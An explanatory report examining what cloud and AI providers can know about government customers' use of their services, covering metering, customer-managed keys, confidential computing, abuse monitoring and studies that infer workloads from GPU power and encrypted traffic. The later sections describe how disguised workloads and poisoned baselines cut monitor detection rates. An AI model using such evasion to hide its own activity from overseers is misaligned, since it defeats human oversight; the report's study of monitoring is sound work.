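# Can a cloud or AI provider know how a government customer uses its infrastructure?

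## What it means for a provider to know how its service is used

Armies, intelligence agencies and police forces rent computing and artificial intelligence from private companies. When reporters or employees ask what these customers do with it, the companies often answer that they do not know and cannot find out. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) reported that it had found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms of service. In September the company cut off services to a unit within the ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that, without opening the ministry's files, the company had found evidence supporting parts of a press report about mass surveillance. Whether Microsoft could have known in May what it knew in September depends a good deal on what counts as knowing.

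### What a provider sells

A provider is a company that runs a cloud service or supplies an AI model. In cloud computing, a customer rents computing over a network instead of owning the machines. *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST SP 800-145* (Simmon, 2018) explains the definition of cloud computing written by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is accepted worldwide. The definition separates cloud services by how much of the work the provider does. An infrastructure customer gets processing power, storage and networks, and runs whatever software it likes on them. A platform customer gets tools and a place to run its own applications. A software customer gets a finished program, such as web-based email, which the provider runs.

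Ready-made AI services are at the finished end of this range, where the customer sends in a recording and gets back a text. Providers also sell access to general-purpose AI models, which answer written requests (prompts), and the time of engineers who design and repair customers' systems. The Israeli ministry bought across most of this range. Microsoft lists software, professional services, storage and computing on its Azure cloud, and AI services including translation. Sometimes a government buys through an integrator, a contractor such as Palantir that builds a provider's model or cloud into a system it sells to the government. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a broader term, "downstream AI developer", for anyone who builds on an existing model.

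Very little of this was designed for military use. Amazon Transcribe, for example, turns speech into text. When AWS (2019), Amazon's cloud business, opened the service in its region for US government customers, it suggested uses such as analysing recorded calls at contact centres and subtitling video. Hospitals want transcripts too, so the AWS manual for the product has a section on eligibility under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026) traces AWS's long history with intelligence agencies to a $600 million CIA contract in 2013. AWS now runs a separate Top Secret cloud for the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and their partners. Turning speech into text is the same task whoever is speaking, and whether or not they know they are being recorded, so one kind of product can serve both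 a hospital and a spy agency.

Such products are usually called dual-use. EU export law, as EUR-Lex summarises it, defines dual-use items as those, including software, that can serve both civil and military purposes. By that definition almost everything a provider sells is dual-use, although the law requires export licences only for listed items and for certain intended uses. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) calls AI the "quintessential dual-use technology" because it applies to so many tasks. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (2026) is more helpful here. It treats dual use as relational, meaning that the use depends on the organisation and the problem as well as on what the technology can do. If that is right, a provider can understand its own product perfectly and still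 not know what a particular customer uses it for.

It also makes the limits of a provider's concern hard to set. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, asks whether a company that objects to surveillance on its cloud should also worry about a government's use of Word, Excel or Windows. Perhaps it should, but it would know less about that use, because spreadsheet software on a ministry's laptop sends its maker little information about the work, whereas a cloud service measures how much its customers use.

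### Five things a provider might know

Suppose a defence ministry buys storage and speech transcription from a provider. The provider might know who the customer is, which services it uses, what the content is, what purpose the work serves, and what effect the work has. It would need different evidence to know each of these.

Usage attribution means linking activity on a service to a particular organisation, unit and purpose. The organisation seems the easiest of these to identify. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how providers could help governments to regulate the most powerful AI systems, drew on interviews and providers' privacy policies. It found that providers already collect names, billing addresses, payment details and the network addresses from which customers connect. Customers can fake much of this, but a defence ministry has little reason to. It is harder to tell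 which part of the ministry is using the service. The payroll office and the interception unit may share one contract, and an invoice made out to "Ministry of Defence" identifies only the organisation. The invoice may instead name an integrator. Separate accounts for each unit would help the provider tell them apart. Simmon notes that organisations use cloud metering internally to track what each of their parts consumes.

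Providers know most about consumption, because metering is part of what defines a cloud service. NIST's definition requires that the provider can monitor and report the use of resources, "providing transparency for both the provider and consumer". These metadata show which services ran, when, where, how much and under which account, but don't include the files themselves. They can be detailed. AWS's *Monitoring Amazon Transcribe with Amazon CloudWatch* describes metrics that count requests and measure the length of each recording in seconds. The customer can break them down by language and by type of service (standard, medical or call analytics), and AWS keeps them for 15 months. AWS's *CloudWatch metrics and dimensions for Amazon Translate* describes a similar metric that counts the characters translated for each pair of languages.

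Suppose the ministry transcribes a million hours of audio in the language of a neighbouring country in one month. That could be twenty million three-minute phone calls, or the output of about 1,400 radio and television stations, recorded round the clock to follow the foreign news. The average length of a recording would help to tell the two apart, unless the ministry joined its calls into longer files before sending them. A million hours of speech at ordinary telephone quality fills about 29 terabytes, so if the storage on the ministry's bill grows by that much every month and never shrinks, the ministry is probably deleting nothing. These metered figures narrow the possibilities a great deal but don't settle which one is true.

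AWS offers metrics so that customers can monitor their own systems, which does not mean that anyone at AWS reads them. But a provider that charges by use must keep some record of that use, and *Governing Through the Cloud* rates billing data as very difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also points out that one provider's metadata do not cover a customer's own machines or other providers. If the ministry stored its recordings with one company and transcribed them on its own servers, the storage company would see only that the archive was growing.

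Customer content means the files, messages, prompts and outputs that a customer stores or processes on the service. To know it, someone at the provider would have to open a recording or transcript, or run a classifier over them, an automated program that sorts activity or text into categories such as permitted and prohibited. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers typically cannot keep or inspect customers' code and data, and have designed their systems that way. What counts as content depends partly on how it is defined. The definition in AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* includes the results a customer computes but excludes the names of storage containers, descriptive tags and access rules. If a ministry engineer stored intercepted calls in a container named "intercepted-calls-north", the name would not be customer content, though the calls would be. AWS advises customers to keep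 sensitive information out of such labels, which limits what the provider can learn from them if customers follow the advice.

Purpose is the reason for the work, and content may not reveal it. A transcript of two people arranging a dinner would not show whether the ministry held a warrant for one of them, recorded everyone in the district, or was testing how the software handled a dialect. Better evidence is likely to be in the provider's business records about the customer, meaning contracts, invoices, support tickets, emails and engineers' notes. An engineer whom the ministry asks to speed up searches across millions of short phone recordings quickly learns more about purpose than the billing department does. A provider can also require the customer to state its purpose. EU exporters who apply for a licence must name the end-user and the end-use separately, according to EUR-Lex, so the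 law already treats the user's identity as insufficient to show the use.

The effect is what happens to people afterwards. A transcript might lead to an arrest, an air strike, a hostage rescue, or nothing. Usage meters don't record these outcomes, and even a provider that read every transcript would see only the text it returned to the ministry. Evidence of effects comes from witnesses, courts, journalists and sometimes the ministry's own staff.

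Someone can have one of these kinds of knowledge without having the ones before it. A sales manager may know the purpose without ever having seen the usage figures, and a newspaper reader may know the effect before anyone at the provider has connected it with an account. A provider's acceptable use policy, the contract terms that set out what a customer may not do with a service, mostly concerns purposes and effects. Microsoft's terms, for example, forbid mass surveillance of civilians and uses that inflict harm on people. But the data a provider collects in the ordinary course of business mostly covers identity and consumption. A company can therefore hold complete billing records and still have no direct evidence on whether a customer has broken its rules. If it says it found no evidence of a breach, the strength of that statement depends on what it searched and how thoroughly.

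### Four meanings of "we did not know"

When a provider says it did not know how a government customer was using its service, it may mean that it could not see what the customer was doing, that it had promised not to look, that it did not ask, or that the customer had described the use differently. Companies do not always say which they mean.

When a provider says it could not see how a customer used its service, it is making a technical claim, and several arrangements can make that claim at least partly true. With customer-managed keys, the customer holds the encryption keys and can limit the provider's access to stored data. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and shields them from the machine's operator during processing. An air-gapped system has no physical connection to the internet or to the provider's own network. A sovereign cloud is built to be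 under the control of a single state's law, staff or keys, which may or may not shut the provider out. Testing the claim requires engineering documents, a record of who holds the keys and, ideally, an inspection by someone outside the company. It also requires knowing exactly what the provider could not see. If the customer holds the keys to its recordings, the provider cannot play them, but it still knows how many terabytes they fill. In May 2025, Microsoft made a claim of this kind about customers' own servers and devices and about the Israeli ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. Because the claim was limited to those places, it was more believable than a claim that Microsoft could see nothing at all.

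A provider that says it promised not to look at customer data concedes that it might have been able to. The evidence for whether it looked is the wording of the promise, its exceptions, and the logs that show whether staff kept to it. AWS combines a promise with a technical barrier. It forbids its staff remote access to customer data and designs its systems to prevent it, except where the customer requests access, the law demands it, or AWS needs it to prevent fraud and abuse. The scope of "abuse" matters a good deal when the customer is the suspected abuser. Providers can also describe a promise as if it were an inability. Smith wrote that outside sources had information Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments", where "could not" refers to a commitment. A commitment about customer content still leaves the provider free to read its own business records, as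 Microsoft did.

"We did not ask" is a claim about the provider's conduct, and for many customers not asking is normal. NIST's definition of a cloud includes self-service, meaning that a customer can obtain storage or computing time without dealing with the provider's staff. A defence ministry with a large contract, however, is likely to deal with account managers and engineers who could ask. The evidence would be the forms the provider used before signing, the file of any internal review, and emails showing whether an employee raised a concern and what happened next. Companies that accept a duty of human rights due diligence, the continuing work of finding, preventing and reporting harms linked to their business, have in effect agreed to ask. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* commits the company to better reviews before it signs national-security contracts.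 This suggests Microsoft could have asked more questions, but does not establish which ones it failed to ask. Failing to ask can also become wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true, and which some laws treat as knowledge.

The last case is a provider that did ask and says it got a false or incomplete answer. To support this claim, it needs a document showing who at the ministry made the statement, when, and in what words. Such statements are easy to collect and hard to check, as *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) concedes in its proposal that providers should vet their largest customers. They also go out of date, since a ministry may honestly describe a project at signing and use the same account for something else two years later. But if a provider relies on the customer's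 word, others can compare that word with everything else the provider had on file. If the ministry declared that it was transcribing its own training lectures, and the bill showed a million hours a month in a foreign language, the provider had enough information to doubt the answer without playing any recordings.

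## What each kind of deployment lets the provider see

How much a provider sees depends on where the customer's work runs, who holds the encryption keys and whose employees run the machines. The defence ministry with a million hours of recordings a month could keep them in an ordinary public cloud, on servers on its own premises, or in one of several arrangements in between. In most of these, the provider can see the ministry's bill but not the content of the recordings.

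### The ordinary public cloud

Suppose the ministry opens a standard account, rents storage and uploads its recordings. Besides the account details and metered totals, the provider gets a record of each upload, including its time, its size and the network address it came from. If the ministry also rents virtual machines (shares of a physical computer that behave like separate computers), the provider logs when they start, stop and fail.

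Unless the ministry encrypted the recordings before sending them, the provider's software can decrypt them, because it has to return readable files on request. Technical controls and rules together keep the provider's staff from opening the recordings, and companies differ in how much they rely on each.

AWS limits its own access mainly through the design of its servers, called the Nitro System. AWS says that no person or system can log in to these servers, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine or read its encrypted disks. Staff who maintain a server can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. The claim is easier to believe because the design makes AWS's own work harder. When a subtle fault appears, its engineers cannot examine it on the machine where it happened, and have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test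 hardware. AWS has also written the restrictions into its service terms. They cover rented machines and their disks, but not finished services such as transcription, where AWS's own program has to process the audio.

Microsoft relies more visibly on approvals. In 2025, it described its procedure for Azure, Customer Lockbox, as follows. A technician at the ministry opens a support ticket, and a Microsoft engineer tries to fix the problem with standard tools and the data that the service generates about itself. If that fails, the engineer requests temporary extra permissions. An automated system assesses the request, and a Microsoft manager may also have to approve it. If the engineer needs the customer's data, the system emails an approver at the ministry, who can read the ticket and accept or refuse. The request lapses if nobody answers within four days. Approval lasts for a stated period,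 and the customer gets a log.

Customers have to switch Lockbox on, and it has exceptions. Microsoft does not ask for the customer's approval when it answers a legal demand or in an emergency that needs urgent action, which can include an outage or the investigation of a security or abuse incident. Engineers may also see data by accident, such as when they capture network traffic to find a fault. Microsoft says that the emergencies are rare and that most don't require customer data. Still, its staff evidently have the technical means to access some content without the customer's consent. Contract and company policy determine whether Microsoft may use that access to check if a ministry is breaking the acceptable use policy.

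Google offers customers a similar right of refusal and a log of what its staff do with their data, according to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency documentation*. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* states that the log omits access that the law forbids Google to disclose, and queries that do not target customer data, such as one for the average size of records in a database shared by several customers. Google's staff can therefore measure records in bulk without leaving an entry that any customer would see. For Google's platform for building AI agents, Google Cloud's *Supported services* warns that staff access to customers' data "isn't always logged".

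### Government and sovereign regions

If the ministry moves to a region reserved for governments, or to a sovereign cloud, its requests generate the same kinds of record, but who can read them depends on who runs the infrastructure. If the provider's own local employees run it, the company still meters everything, although a manager at headquarters may have to ask a colleague who has access. If a local partner runs it, the partner may keep the logs and pass on only the totals the provider needs to bill for its software.

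Keeping a deployment in a particular region, or calling it sovereign, may change little about what the provider can see. For AI models that customers deploy in the European Economic Area, Microsoft uses reviewers located there to examine suspicious prompts, but they are still Microsoft employees. The documentation site for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud includes a page titled *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, about AWS's service for renting AI models from several developers. On that page, AWS reserves the right to store and review certain prompts, though it warns that services may differ in the sovereign region. To learn whether "sovereign" excludes the provider, a ministry official would have to find out who employs the operators and where the logs go.

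### Customer-managed keys

Cloud companies normally encrypt stored data with keys that they manage themselves. This protects the ministry's data if someone steals a disk, but the provider can still decrypt it. With customer-managed keys, the ministry controls the key needed to decrypt its data.

The storage service usually encrypts each recording with a data key, has a key service encrypt that data key under the ministry's master key, and stores the encrypted key next to the recording. When the ministry requests a recording, the storage service sends the encrypted data key to the key service, which checks the ministry's rules and returns the decrypted key. The storage service then decrypts the recording in its own memory and sends it to the ministry. If the ministry withdraws its permission, the key service stops decrypting data keys, and once any temporary copies of those keys have expired,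 nobody can read the archive, including the ministry.

How much this limits the provider's access depends on where the master key is kept. If it is in the provider's own key service, the ministry is trusting the provider to follow the ministry's rules. If the ministry keeps the master key with someone else, the provider has to request access to it each time, and Google's Key Access Justifications feature gives the customer a reason for each request. The strictest option is for the ministry to encrypt the recordings before uploading them and never share the key, so that the provider can only store the files.

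Encrypting the calls hardly changes what the provider can measure. At ordinary telephone quality, a three-minute call takes up about 1.4 megabytes, and a standard cipher adds only a few dozen bytes. The ministry could disguise call lengths by padding every file to the same size, but it would pay to store the padding. The provider also knows how often someone retrieves the files, because it charges for traffic as well as storage. Labels also remain unencrypted, and AWS may use their text for billing or diagnostic logs, according to AWS's *Data protection*.

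Data also has to be decrypted before most kinds of processing. Techniques for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but they are much slower. If the ministry runs an encrypted archive through the provider's transcription service, the provider's software handles readable audio and produces readable text. The software may delete both within seconds, and perhaps no employee ever accesses them. But if the provider were asked about the transcripts, it would be misleading to answer that it holds no keys to the archive.

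### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect data during that processing. In its stricter form, the processor encrypts what it writes to memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the machine's operators and their management software can read only ciphertext there. The ministry also needs evidence that it is dealing with such a chip and the right program, so before it sends anything, the chip issues a signed statement that includes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. This step is called attestation. The ministry releases its decryption key only if the fingerprint matches the one it expects. The program then decrypts the recordings inside the shielded area, transcribes them, and encrypts the text before sending it out.

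AWS applies the term more broadly. It says every virtual machine on the Nitro System already has this protection, with no change to the customer's software, because AWS built no way for its operators to get in. The customer is therefore relying on AWS's design, its contract terms and the outside reviewers who examined the system. Customers who want more protection can use attestation themselves. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains how to set up machines that even their own administrators cannot enter. If the ministry did this, neither AWS's engineers nor the ministry's technicians could tell an investigator what the machine had been working on.

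The provider can still count machine-hours, memory and traffic. It may also have written the program inside the shield. A transcription program has to read the audio, and its author could have built it to report what it finds. The program's fingerprint is therefore reassuring only to a customer that has inspected the source code behind it or trusts someone who has. The hardware also has to resist people who can take it apart, because the machine is in the provider's building. If the program doesn't leak the content and the hardware resists tampering, the provider can truthfully say that it has no access to the content.

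### The customer's own servers and air-gapped clouds

Metering mostly stops when the ministry buys a licence and installs transcription software on servers it owns. The seller knows who bought the licence and usually for how many users or processors. If the servers connect to the internet, the seller may also know which updates they download. Some programs send usage statistics and crash reports. A crash report records what the software was doing when it failed and can include part of the computer's memory, and so some of the content. A defence ministry can normally switch these reports off or block them. The seller's support desk still sees whatever the ministry's technicians put in their tickets.

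Microsoft's *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025) is therefore reasonable in denying that the company can see a customer's everyday use. That denial doesn't extend to what Microsoft sold or what its support staff and consultants heard.

In an air-gapped cloud, updates go in on physical media or through closely controlled equipment, and no logs come out unless somebody exports them. The system still measures usage, because operators need to know when the disks are filling up, but the measurements stay inside. The provider's headquarters may receive a monthly total for the invoice. If the provider charges a fixed price for capacity, headquarters may learn only how much equipment the provider delivered and when the customer ordered more.

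The air gap separates networks, but the provider may have employees on both sides. If the ministry operates the system itself, the provider knows little about its use after installation. If the provider's own security-cleared staff operate it, they can see the same kinds of logs as operators of an ordinary cloud. A company spokesman outside could then say "we can't see it" in good faith while a colleague inside was looking at the usage figures.

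### AI models and the companies behind them

A general-purpose AI model has to process a readable prompt somewhere. Often two companies are involved, the developer that trained the model and the cloud company that hosts it. How the customer bought access determines which of them handles the prompt.

A customer that uses an AI developer's own interface sends its prompts to the developer. If the customer goes through a cloud provider, which company handles the data depends on the product. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes the arrangements for its Claude models. Anthropic handles the data on its own interface, on a version of its platform sold through AWS, and for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for AI models. AWS handles it on Amazon Bedrock. Google Cloud sells Claude in two versions, with Anthropic handling the data in one and Google in the other. An agency that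 says it uses Claude "on AWS" may or may not be sending its prompts to Anthropic.

On Bedrock, technical controls separate the model's developer from customers' data. When a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the model and the software that runs it into an account that belongs to AWS's own team. The developer has no access to that account, so it cannot read the logs, prompts or answers. Microsoft makes a comparable promise about the OpenAI models it hosts, saying that customers' prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI and that the models don't interact with any service OpenAI runs. Claude in Foundry follows different rules, so a Microsoft customer has to check the rules for each model.

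The rules also change quickly, so a statement from Anthropic that it cannot see what Bedrock customers do would need a date. The April 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described fully automatic checks with no human access to prompts, though AWS might share anonymised statistics from its classifiers with model developers. In June, AWS launched Claude Fable 5 and told customers to select a setting that let Bedrock keep their prompts and share them with the model's developer, Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that there was no other setting for that model. By November, according to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS had replaced this arrangement with one in which it keeps the prompts for up to 30 days and its own staff may review them, but it does not pass them to Anthropic. Under Anthropic's own policy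 for these models, the data also stays within AWS, so it is unclear whether Anthropic ever received any.

An integrator adds another company to the chain. Suppose it builds a model into an analysis product for the ministry and runs it on Bedrock. The ministry's analysts type questions into the integrator's program, which adds instructions and documents and sends everything to the model. AWS sees the integrator's account and the volume of requests. The model's developer sees neither the prompts nor the analysts. The integrator probably knows the purpose best, since it designed the screens and connected the databases. But if the ministry runs the product on its own network, even the integrator may not know how it is used from day to day.

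If the integrator had used the developer's own interface, the developer would have received the prompts under the integrator's name. It would have had the content without necessarily knowing the customer, the reverse of what usually happens in a cloud. Anthropic lets businesses submit profiles of their end customers, so an integrator could tell it more about the customer. If AWS's checks on Bedrock find a possible violation, AWS may email the address on the account to ask about the use, and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply. If the account is the integrator's, the email goes to the integrator and may not reach the government customer.

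### Abuse monitoring and the exemptions from it

Companies that handle prompts inspect them, at least by machine, in a practice called abuse monitoring. It is the main reason the claim "nobody looks at customer content" is rarely true of AI services.

On Azure, programs scan for signs that a customer is breaking the rules. When they find some, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review, usually by other AI models and, if necessary, by authorised Microsoft employees. These employees can open only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. They look it up one request at a time from secured computers, and a team manager must first grant them temporary access.

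Customers can apply for an exemption, which Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring. Microsoft offers it to eligible customers whose data are highly confidential, or who have no right to let Microsoft's staff read them. A defence ministry fits that description well. For an exempt customer, Microsoft does not store prompts for human review or have people read them. The customer can verify this in its account settings, where the "ContentLogging" field shows "false". Microsoft may still run automated scans. If these suggest severe or repeated abuse, it can restrict the account or ask the customer to accept human review again. It warns that its detection may be less accurate without human review. Microsoft therefore still has some means of noticing misuse by an exempt ministry.

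Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and answers for its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, wherever customers use the models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker may reword a forbidden request hundreds of times until one version works, and a state-sponsored spying campaign may be spread over many sessions. Where Anthropic holds the data, its staff can't read it by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that its automated systems have flagged. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

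Many business customers had earlier obtained zero data retention, under which a company does not store prompts and answers after it returns the answer. The model still processes the prompt, and providers keep some data. Anthropic may keep flagged exchanges for up to two years, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

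Zero retention mostly takes away the developer's ability to check past use. Suppose a newspaper reports in August that the ministry misused a model in May. Under a zero-retention agreement, the developer would have its bills, its classifier results and any exchanges it flagged at the time, but no other prompts from May. With 30-day retention, it would have much the same records, since the May prompts would have expired in June. In both cases, the developer could accurately say it found no evidence of misuse, but that would be little reason to believe none had occurred.

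AWS works with the model's developer to decide requests for zero retention separately for each account and model. So even a developer that never sees a prompt on Bedrock may learn which customers have asked for zero retention, and perhaps why.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both since designed systems that keep the scanning while leaving the content with the customer. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described an arrangement in which the records can be kept in the customer's own cloud storage under the customer's own keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of activity and send warnings directly to the customer, without anyone at Anthropic needing to read anything. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, gives OpenAI the category and severity of each alert, but not the prompts, so that it can decide whether to act. Anthropic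 designed its system largely with banks and other large companies, which want to know about rogue employees and stolen passwords. But if a government ministry is itself misusing the model, sending the warning to the ministry may accomplish very little.

These systems also probably would not notice a surveillance programme. Anthropic says that its automated monitoring looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials. Translating twenty million phone calls does not resemble any of these. The rules may also be different for a government. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* allows contracts that adapt its restrictions to an agency's mission and legal powers. For example, Anthropic may permit selected agencies to analyse foreign intelligence. If a contract permits such work, a flag on an intercepted conversation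 would be a false alarm.

### What people learn

A provider learns about a customer through its staff as well as its machines, and customer-managed keys don't limit what those staff see and hear. Support engineers read tickets, consultants sit in meetings, and engineers posted to a customer's site see diagrams and screens and hear what people there complain about.

A provider may have to learn what a government wants its help for before it can decide whether to give it. In the weeks after 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government limited emergency support outside their normal contract, to help rescue hostages. It approved some requests and refused others, and it could hardly have judged them carefully without asking what each was for.

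Engineers can also pass what they know to management through a company's internal channels. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of what the company calls Sensitive Uses of AI between July 2025 and June 2026. Staff who build custom systems for customers submitted about 30 per cent of the cases, or around 135. They presumably had to explain what the customer wanted to do, so each of these reviews should have left a written record of the customer's purpose.

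An engineer with a security clearance may learn exactly what a system is for and be forbidden by law to tell a manager who has none. Google's planned Classified Team for its Israeli government contract could receive information that the company itself could not. Similarly, Anthropic sells a line of AI models called Claude Gov to US national security agencies and limits access to people who work in classified environments, so most of its own employees could not watch the models in use there. When only cleared employees know how a customer uses a system, it is hard to say whether the company knows, but it would be false to say that nobody there does.

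### Testing the phrase "no visibility"

The table shows which of the five kinds of knowledge each deployment gives the provider. It assumes the customer is open about its identity. The bottom two rows show what the model's developer sees, which is less than what the cloud host or integrator sees. The entries under purpose depend mostly on people and paperwork.

| Deployment | Who the customer is | Services and amounts | Content | Purpose | Effect | Is "no visibility" true? |
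|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary public cloud | Yes | In detail | Often technically readable; rules and design restrict staff | Partly, from sales, support and reviews | No | No |
| Government or sovereign region | Yes | In detail, perhaps only for local operators | As above, for fewer people | As above | No | No, at least for whoever runs it |
| Customer-managed keys | Yes | In detail | Stored files only when the key is available; readable during processing | As above | No | No |
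| Confidential computing | Yes | Machine-hours, memory, traffic | No, if the hardware and software hold up | As above | No | Of content only |
| Licensed software on the customer's servers | The buyer | Licences and perhaps updates | Only scraps in crash reports or tickets | From sales and support | No | Largely, of daily use |
| Air-gapped cloud | Yes | Totals or capacity outside; full logs inside | Not outside; perhaps for staff inside | Perhaps known to cleared staff | No | Largely, for headquarters |
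| AI model, developer's own interface | The account holder | In detail | Read by machines; by people in limited cases | Partly, from prompts and sales | No | No |
| AI model on Bedrock, or an OpenAI model on Azure | Sometimes | Perhaps sales totals | No | Little | No | Largely |
| AI model in an integrator's product | Often only the integrator | The integrator's total, if any | Only if prompts go through the developer's interface | Little | No | Depends on the route |

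The phrase is false when a provider uses it about its own public cloud, whatever the provider has promised about content, because the provider has to measure usage to bill for it. The phrase is close to accurate for software on the customer's premises and for a sealed network that the customer operates. For the deployments in the rows between, it usually means that the provider can't or won't read the content.

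Companies also conflate visibility with control. In April 2026 Anthropic told a US appeals court that once the Pentagon deploys its technology it has no visibility, no technical ability to intervene and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Newsday said the filing was about classified military networks. S&P Global reported that at a hearing in a parallel case, Anthropic's lawyer said the company cannot alter Claude or access to it on government systems, and the government's lawyer did not dispute this. That concession covers only control, and a company that cannot change a model might still receive a monthly count of its use or have a cleared engineer in the room. To establish that Anthropic could see nothing, a court would also need to know what logs the network keeps, who exports them, and whether any Anthropic employee works inside it.

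## Experiments on inferring use without reading content

A provider that can't open a customer's files can still measure how much power the chips processing them draw, how busy those chips are, and when and how much data crosses the network. Researchers have tested what they can infer about the work from these measurements. AI companies have also built programs that read conversations and pass on only summaries, so that no employee has to see the originals. Most of these methods can distinguish one kind of activity from another, but they rarely show what the activity is for.

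### Power and processor readings

Most research on classifying computing work comes from people who want to verify future agreements on powerful AI. They mainly want to know whether a chip is training a model (adjusting the model's internal numbers using examples) or doing inference (running a finished model). The ministry's transcription would be inference.

The experiment closest to a cloud provider's situation assumes a tenant who rents graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) and controls the software on them but not the underlying machine. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine measurements that NVIDIA GPUs report, such as power draw, temperature and memory in use. Taking these readings every second doesn't measurably slow the customer's work and exposes none of its data. The 1,404 recordings,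 from nine GPU models, included 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier that learned from some of the recordings distinguished training from everything else in the rest with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It caught 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the non-training recordings.

This works because training on a piece of text takes more energy than running inference on it. Training does the same computation as inference, plus a second stage that takes about twice as much. A customer can spread the extra energy use over time but can't avoid it.

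One of the inference workloads was Whisper, a model that turns speech into text. The correct label for Whisper was "not training", the same as for chatbots and image generators, whatever the recordings contained. Rahman and Tajdari cite another system, WAVE, that does distinguish between families of inference, with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. But it relies on much more detailed counters, and reading them adds at least 1,200 per cent to the running time, which no paying customer would accept.

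Whoever controls a machine's software can falsify what its chips report. This is a small problem for a cloud provider monitoring a tenant but a large one for anyone trying to monitor a ministry's own servers. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped a current sensor around a GPU's power cables instead of relying on the chip's own reports. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, all on one GPU. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

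Customers often tell a provider what they are doing, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests whether power readings can be used to check such statements. Kimpson recorded the current that a GPU draws while idle and while answering prompts, and fitted a model that raises an alarm at anything else. The model needed no examples of forbidden work. In a day of test recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

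The check depends on the recordings used as its baseline. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 five-second stretches of permitted work. Adding 18 stretches of training to these recordings reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero, and there were no false alarms to indicate that the monitor had stopped working. If a provider took its baseline from a ministry that was already breaking the rules, the monitor would treat the violation as normal. The current would also probably look much the same whether the ministry was transcribing lectures, as it had declared, or phone calls.

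Measurements of a whole building are easier to arrange but harder to interpret. When thousands of chips train one model together, they compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector for this rhythm and tested it on simulated data. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found at least 96 per cent of training runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. But other work can produce a similar rhythm, and Kimpson and colleagues give inference in large batches as an example. The detector might therefore mistake a ministry's bulk processing of a month of recordings for training.

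A customer who disguises its activity weakens all of these methods. On the hardest disguised workloads, detection fell to between 43 and 87 per cent for Rahman and Tajdari. For Gargiulo and Kulp it fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, until they added a rule aimed at that disguise. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, which would hurt a company racing its competitors but might matter less to an intelligence agency. Disguise is less effective against longer monitoring. In the simulated building, the most effective disguise hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but a full day of monitoring still detected 87 per cent of the runs. A provider would have many more chances to detect a surveillance programme that ran for years.

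These readings help a provider learn which services the customer uses, one of the five things it might know. They add little if the ministry buys a finished transcription service, because the bill already lists "transcription". They are more useful when the ministry rents bare machines and runs its own software, because the bill then shows only machine-hours. The readings don't establish whether the work is allowed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal to record the network traffic of whole AI clusters, expressly leaves that question to others and offers only "raw evidence of compute use".

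### Encrypted conversations

Chat services usually send an answer a few characters or words at a time. As with stored recordings, encryption hides the words but not the length of each piece. Anyone on the network path can record the sequence of lengths and the pauses between pieces.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two Microsoft researchers, tested whether that sequence reveals the topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 commercial AI models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic and tested them on versions of the question not used in training. On a scale where 100 per cent means that the classifier ranks every money-laundering conversation above every other conversation, the score was above 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models.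 The lowest score was 71 per cent, for one of Amazon's models.

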